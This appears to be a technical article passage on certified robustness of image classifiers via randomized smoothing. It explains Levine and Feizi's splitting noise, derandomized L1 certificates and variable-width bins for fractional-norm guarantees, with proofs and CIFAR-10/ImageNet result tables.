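For 0.5 and 0.6, this probability is one in four. The probability that a divider separates the original value from the altered one anywhere in the picture is at most the sum over all coordinates:

$$\sum_i\frac{|\delta_i|}{\Lambda}=\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\Lambda}.$$

When the network receives exactly the same input for both pictures, it gives them the same label, so each label's share of the vote can change by at most the L1 distance divided by Λ. The guaranteed distance is ΛG/2, where G is the gap between the two leading labels' vote shares. If Λ is 12 and those shares are 60% and 20%, the label is safe up to an L1 distance of 2.4.

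Even a unanimous vote gives a guarantee of only Λ/2, so large certificates need a Λ well above 1. A divider then falls between 0 and 1 with probability 1/Λ, and otherwise the network gets no information about the value. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, Λ was about 12.1, so each view of a picture hid about 92% of the channel values completely and showed only whether each of the others lay above or below a random divider. The smoothed classifier still labelled 65.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

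Uniform noise with λ = Λ/2 has the same rate of change and hides just as much, but is harder for a network to handle. With λ = 1.5, any noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely whatever the original pixel was, so the network has to learn to ignore that whole range. Splitting noise replaces all these uninformative values with a single constant.

### Linking the offsets to make the average exact

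The proof adds up the probabilities for the coordinates, which is valid even if their offsets depend on each other. Levine and Feizi used this to eliminate random sampling.

In an ordinary image file, every channel value is a multiple of 1/255. It is enough to place the dividers halfway between these levels, which leaves 255Λ possible offsets. If each of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image had its own independent offset, there would be 255^3072 combinations even at Λ = 1. Levine and Feizi instead fix a list of shifts vᵢ before training and vary only one base offset s:

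$$s_i=(s+v_i)\bmod \Lambda .$$

Each coordinate still takes each of its possible offsets equally often, so the proof holds. But there are now only 255Λ cases, few enough to run the classifier on all of them. At the highest noise level, this takes about 3,100 runs of the network instead of 100,000. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise. The vote shares are exact, so the certificate has no failure probability and can use the runner-up's true share.

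The shifts are necessary because with Λ = 12 and one offset shared by every coordinate, no divider would fall inside the range in 11 of 12 runs. The network would receive the same blank image in those 11.

Linking doesn't work for added noise. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels that receive the same uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the network votes "cat" whenever the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels out in this comparison, so the picture (0.8, 0.2) gets every vote for "cat" and (0.6, 0.4) gets none. The L1 distance between them is 0.4, so the share of "cat" votes should change by at most 40 percentage points. With linked bins of width 1, the shared divider separates the two pictures only if it lands between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. That happens 40% of the time, so the limit holds.

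The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best over all the noise levels tested, and the figures in the last two columns are also the best over two training methods.

| L1 budget | Laplace noise | Uniform noise | Splitting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 39% | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 7% | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 3% | 27.1% | 36.5% |

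To separate the causes of the improvement, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent random offsets. At moderate noise levels, this version did about as well as uniform noise, so most of the gain came from computing the average exactly. At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the clearer input to the network. At the lowest noise level, the methods hardly differed.

Attack experiments on CIFAR-10 typically use an L1 budget of 12, three times the largest in the table. In later experiments with Λ = 30, splitting noise certified at least 15.1% of images at that budget, but the classifier labelled only 44.4% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and Hein's adversarially trained model classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly and 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack. The two classifiers differ, so the gap between 15.1% and 60.3% doesn't measure how loose the proof is.

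### Later work on L1 certificates

All the guarantees so far protect against some perturbations that an attacker can't use. On a 0-to-1 scale, a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but an L1 certificate of 0.5 also covers a rise of 0.5. *Improved l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives formulas that account for the limits on pixel values and reports significantly larger L1 certificates for the same classifiers and noise.

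The usual proofs treat pixel values and noise as exact real numbers, but the programs that apply them round these values. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voracek and Hein (2023) showed how to exploit this rounding to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure for ordinary image files is about as fast as the usual one and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested. Splitting noise with linked offsets should avoid this particular problem, because two images that fall into the same bins give the network bit-for-bit identical inputs.

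*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 84.3% at an L1 budget of 0.5 and 76.1% at a budget of 3. Its comparison lists 69.8% and 29.2% for uniform noise and omits splitting noise. The new method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near each image, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. Levine and Feizi's proof holds for any network and needs no such approximation, so the gap between the two sets of figures may partly reflect their different assumptions.

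Other researchers want one classifier with guarantees under several norms. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* starts from the problem that the best noise for one norm is generally not the best for another.

### Letting the bin width vary

With bins of a fixed width, the probability of separating two values rises in proportion to their difference until it reaches 1. For a fractional budget, this probability must rise steeply at first and then more slowly, because a small change uses more than its proportional share of the budget. Levine and Feizi achieved this in 2022 by choosing the bin width at random for each coordinate.

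Suppose the bin width is 0.25 half of the time and 1 the other half. Two values that differ by 0.1 then fall in different bins with probability ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. This probability rises to 0.625 when the difference is 0.25, 0.75 when it is 0.5, and 1 when it is 1. More than half of the rise occurs as the difference grows from 0 to 0.25.

Mixing many widths can turn this bent line into a smooth curve. Let f(w) be the probability density of widths between 0 and 1, and let m be the probability that the width is exactly 1. For two values that differ by z, every width up to z separates them, and a larger width w separates them with probability z/w. The total probability is

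$$h(z)=\int_0^z f(w)\,dw\;+\;z\int_z^1\frac{f(w)}{w}\,dw\;+\;m\,z .$$

Differentiating once and then again gives

$$h'(z)=\int_z^1\frac{f(w)}{w}\,dw+m,\qquad h''(z)=-\frac{f(z)}{z}.$$

The second equation determines the density needed for a given curve, f(z) = −z h″(z), and the first gives m = h′(1). For h(z) = z^p, the answer is

$$f(z)=p(1-p)\,z^{p-1},\qquad m=p .$$

The density adds up to 1 − p, and together with m the total probability is 1, as it should be.

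At p = 1/2, a difference of 0.25 should lead to separation with probability √0.25 = 0.5. There are three cases:

- The width is at most 0.25, with probability 0.25. A divider always separates the values, which contributes 0.25.
- The width is between 0.25 and 1, also with probability 0.25. A divider separates the values half of the time on average, which contributes 0.125.
- The width is 1, with probability 0.5. A divider separates the values a quarter of the time, which contributes 0.125.

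The contributions add up to 0.5.

The rest of the proof is the same as for L1. The probability that any coordinate changes its bin is at most the sum of |δᵢ|^p, so no label's share can change by more than that sum.

A density can't be negative, so h″ can't be positive and the curve never bends upwards. The method therefore works for every exponent up to 1. It doesn't work for L2 budgets because squaring the differences gives a curve that bends upwards. Levine and Feizi leave exact L2 certificates at ImageNet scale as an open problem.

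On its own, the mixture could never certify more than half a unit of the p-th-power sum. To allow larger certificates, the method hides each value completely with probability 1 − 1/α and uses the mixture the rest of the time. This divides every separation probability by α, so the guarantee becomes

$$\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{2}\,G .$$

With α = 18 and vote shares of 70% and 10%, the classifier's label is safe up to 5.4 units. At p = 1, the mixture contains only width 1, and the method is the same as splitting noise with Λ = α.

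### Replacing the mixture with a finite list

To compute the average exactly, the classifier again has to evaluate a list of equally likely cases. This is harder than for L1 because the formula assigns a different probability to each width, and most of these probabilities are not simple fractions.

One solution, which works poorly, is to use the same width for all coordinates, run every offset for that width, and weight the results by the width's probability. With α = 18, the network receives a blank picture with probability 17/18, so the real picture can influence only a small part of the average. Even with α = 1, the method makes the classifier steadier than it needs to be, which reduces accuracy without increasing the certificate. If two values each change by 0.25, the p-th-power sum at p = 1/2 is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With a shared width, the vote can change by at most √0.5, or about 0.71, because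 the bound depends on the total change.

Levine and Feizi instead wrote a list of B combinations of width and offset, repeating some of them to approximate the right probabilities. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with values that are multiples of 1/5 and a list of ten entries:

| Width | Possible offsets | Copies of each | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
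| Value hidden | – | 2 | 2 |

These entries give a separation probability of 0.3 for a difference of 0.2, 0.6 for a difference of 0.4, and 0.8 for any larger difference. Each coordinate goes through the same list but starts at a different place, so ten runs of the network cover every case.

For real images, the widths are multiples of 1/255. A width of j/255 has j possible offsets, so each copy takes up j entries in the list. The task is to choose a whole number of copies of each width so that the separation probability comes as close as possible to δ^p without exceeding it. This is a mixed-integer linear programme. With 1,000 entries, a solver took about ten minutes or less for each exponent, and the probabilities fell short of δ^p by at most 0.02. The shortfall gives the network slightly less information than the ideal mixture would, but the certificates remain exact because the probability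 never exceeds δ^p.

The solver matters because simple rounding is very inefficient. Levine and Feizi prove that rounding the ideal number of copies down to whole numbers causes an error of less than 32,640/B for a list of B entries, so guaranteeing an error of 0.02 would require about 1.6 million entries.

For a larger α, the method adds entries in which the value is hidden, for a total of 1,000α. At α = 18, certifying a picture therefore takes 18,000 runs of the network. That is less than a fifth of the usual 100,000 for random sampling, but about four times the 4,590 that splitting noise needs for an L1 certificate at Λ = 18. Five random choices of starting places in the list gave certified accuracies within a percentage point of each other.

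### The limit at p = 0

As p approaches zero, the mixture shifts toward narrower bins. In the limit, the network receives each visible value exactly and gets no information about hidden ones. This is a deterministic form of randomized ablation that needs only α runs, with each value visible in exactly one of them. To count pixels instead of channel values, the method shows or hides a pixel's three channels together.

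Each run then uses a different group of pixels, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition, except that the same network handles all the groups.

The deterministic certificates are somewhat smaller than those from random ablation, especially on ImageNet. Suppose each pixel is visible in one run out of 25 and the attacker changes ten pixels. In the deterministic version, each changed pixel may be visible in a different run, so the attacker can influence 40% of the votes. With random selections, several changed pixels sometimes appear in the same run, so the share is only about 34%. Even a unanimous vote can therefore certify at most 12 changed pixels in the deterministic version and 16 in the random one.

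In return, the certificates are exact and much faster to compute. The slowest setting on ImageNet used 100 runs and took 0.13 seconds per image on one GPU. Random ablation took 16 seconds on four GPUs, although Levine and Feizi note that the number of runs explains only part of this difference.

### What the fractional certificates cover

Levine and Feizi report their results as fractional distances, which look very large. With α = 18, the largest possible certificate is 9 in p-th-power units, which is a distance of 9² = 81 at p = 1/2 and 9³ = 729 at p = 1/3. Both allow nine channel values to change from 0 to 1, enough to turn three black pixels white. The attacker could instead change 28 values by 0.1 each at p = 1/2, or 19 values at p = 1/3.

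No earlier method certified robustness for exponents below one, so they compared their certificates with ones converted from L1. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the L1 distance never exceeds the p-th-power sum. An L1 certificate of 3 therefore also guarantees robustness to a p-th-power sum of 3, which is a distance of 9 at p = 1/2. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. Each figure is the best over all values of α up to 18 and both training methods.

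| Exponent | Distance | p-th-power units | Converted from L1 | Variable widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 3.16 | 42.69% (60.42%) | 56.74% (73.22%) |
| 1/2 | 40 | 6.32 | 28.70% (50.11%) | 42.26% (60.44%) |
| 1/2 | 80 | 8.94 | 6.98% (50.11%) | 16.28% (60.44%) |
| 1/3 | 90 | 4.48 | 35.54% (50.11%) | 55.66% (74.57%) |
| 1/3 | 360 | 7.11 | 24.75% (50.11%) | 44.11% (64.30%) |
| 1/3 | 720 | 8.96 | 6.07% (50.11%) | 20.84% (64.30%) |

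Variable widths did better in every row, by 9 to 20 percentage points, and the classifiers were also more accurate on unaltered images.

The sharp drop at the largest distances comes mainly from the limit of 9 units. An image can be certified at a distance of 720 only if the winning label leads by at least 99.6 percentage points. A larger α relaxes this requirement. With α = 30 and p = 1/2, certified accuracy at a distance of 90 was 33.7%, about twice the table's figure for a distance of 80, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 52.6%.

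Results for different exponents are easier to compare when budgets are measured in p-th-power units. At a budget of about 4.5 units, the best certified accuracy was 35.5% for L1, 49.8% for p = 1/2 and 55.7% for p = 1/3. This increase is expected, because the set of permitted perturbations shrinks as the exponent falls.

Levine and Feizi tested 500 ImageNet pictures at p = 1/2. One classifier certified many of them up to a distance close to 80 and still labelled over 50% of unaltered pictures correctly. That distance is equivalent to changing about nine of a picture's 150,528 channel values across their full range.

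### Where the gain comes from

For large α, the fractional certificate and the one converted from L1 use nearly the same formula: both multiply the lead in votes by α/2 and convert the result into a distance. The fractional certificate's advantage therefore comes entirely from the network labelling more individual views correctly. With α = 18 and standard training, the network labelled 49.5% of views correctly with L1 noise, 60.8% at p = 1/2 and 65.4% at p = 1/3. On ImageNet, the figures were 40.4% with L1 noise and 49.8% at p = 1/2.

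In all these cases, each value is visible in one view out of 18, but smaller exponents reveal it more precisely. L1 noise reveals only whether a visible value lies above or below a random threshold. At p = 1/2, half of the visible values fall into narrower bins, with an average width of 1/3. At p = 1/3, two-thirds of them do, and the average width is 1/4.

The network can use this information only if its input includes the width of each bin. A bin from 0.4 to 0.6 and one from 0 to 1 have the same centre, but only the first helps to locate the pixel. Levine and Feizi therefore give the network both ends of every bin. At a distance of 10 with p = 1/2, certified accuracy was 42.7% with L1 noise, 49.8% with variable widths when the network received only the centres, and 56.7% when it received both ends. Supplying the centres twice, to match the larger number of inputs, did not help. About half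 of the improvement comes from varying the widths and half from including them in the input.

### How much the result is worth

The converted L1 certificate is a weak baseline because it protects against many more perturbations than necessary. At a budget of 3.16 units, it covers pictures in which 806 channel values have changed by one brightness level, while the p = 1/2 budget allows only 50 such changes. As expected, the comparison shows that a classifier built for a fractional budget does better than one built for a larger set of attacks. Voracek and Hein's formulas might also narrow the gap if they carry over to splitting noise, since they increase L1 certificates without changing the classifier.

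For small budgets, the conversion can even be better than variable widths. With α = 1, the L1 method can certify a distance of up to 0.5 at any exponent, but variable widths reach only 0.25 at p = 1/2. This matters little in practice, because larger values of α give much larger certificates.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is a more serious drawback. The variable-width classifiers in the table correctly classify 60% to 75% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.0% for the unprotected network in Levine and Feizi's ablation experiments. They therefore make roughly three to six times as many errors on these images, while protecting against at most nine fully changed values.

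If the attacker has an L0 budget, voting methods give much stronger guarantees. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to 24 pixels, or up to 72 channel values. But a fractional certificate can cover a faint change to hundreds of pixels, which their guarantee doesn't. This extra protection is useful only against an attacker who combines a few large changes with many small ones. No fractional attacks had emerged by 2022, and Levine and Feizi themselves call the threat model "narrow".

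They report no attacks on their own classifiers, so there is no upper bound to show how much the certified 56.74% might improve. A simple first test at that budget would be an L0 attack that changes at most three channel values across the whole image. A full fractional attack would take a lot of computation, since evaluating one of these classifiers once takes up to 18,000 runs of the network.

The 2022 paper appears to be the only one so far with certificates designed for exponents below one. Its results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore have not been independently replicated, and there is no competing method to compare them with.
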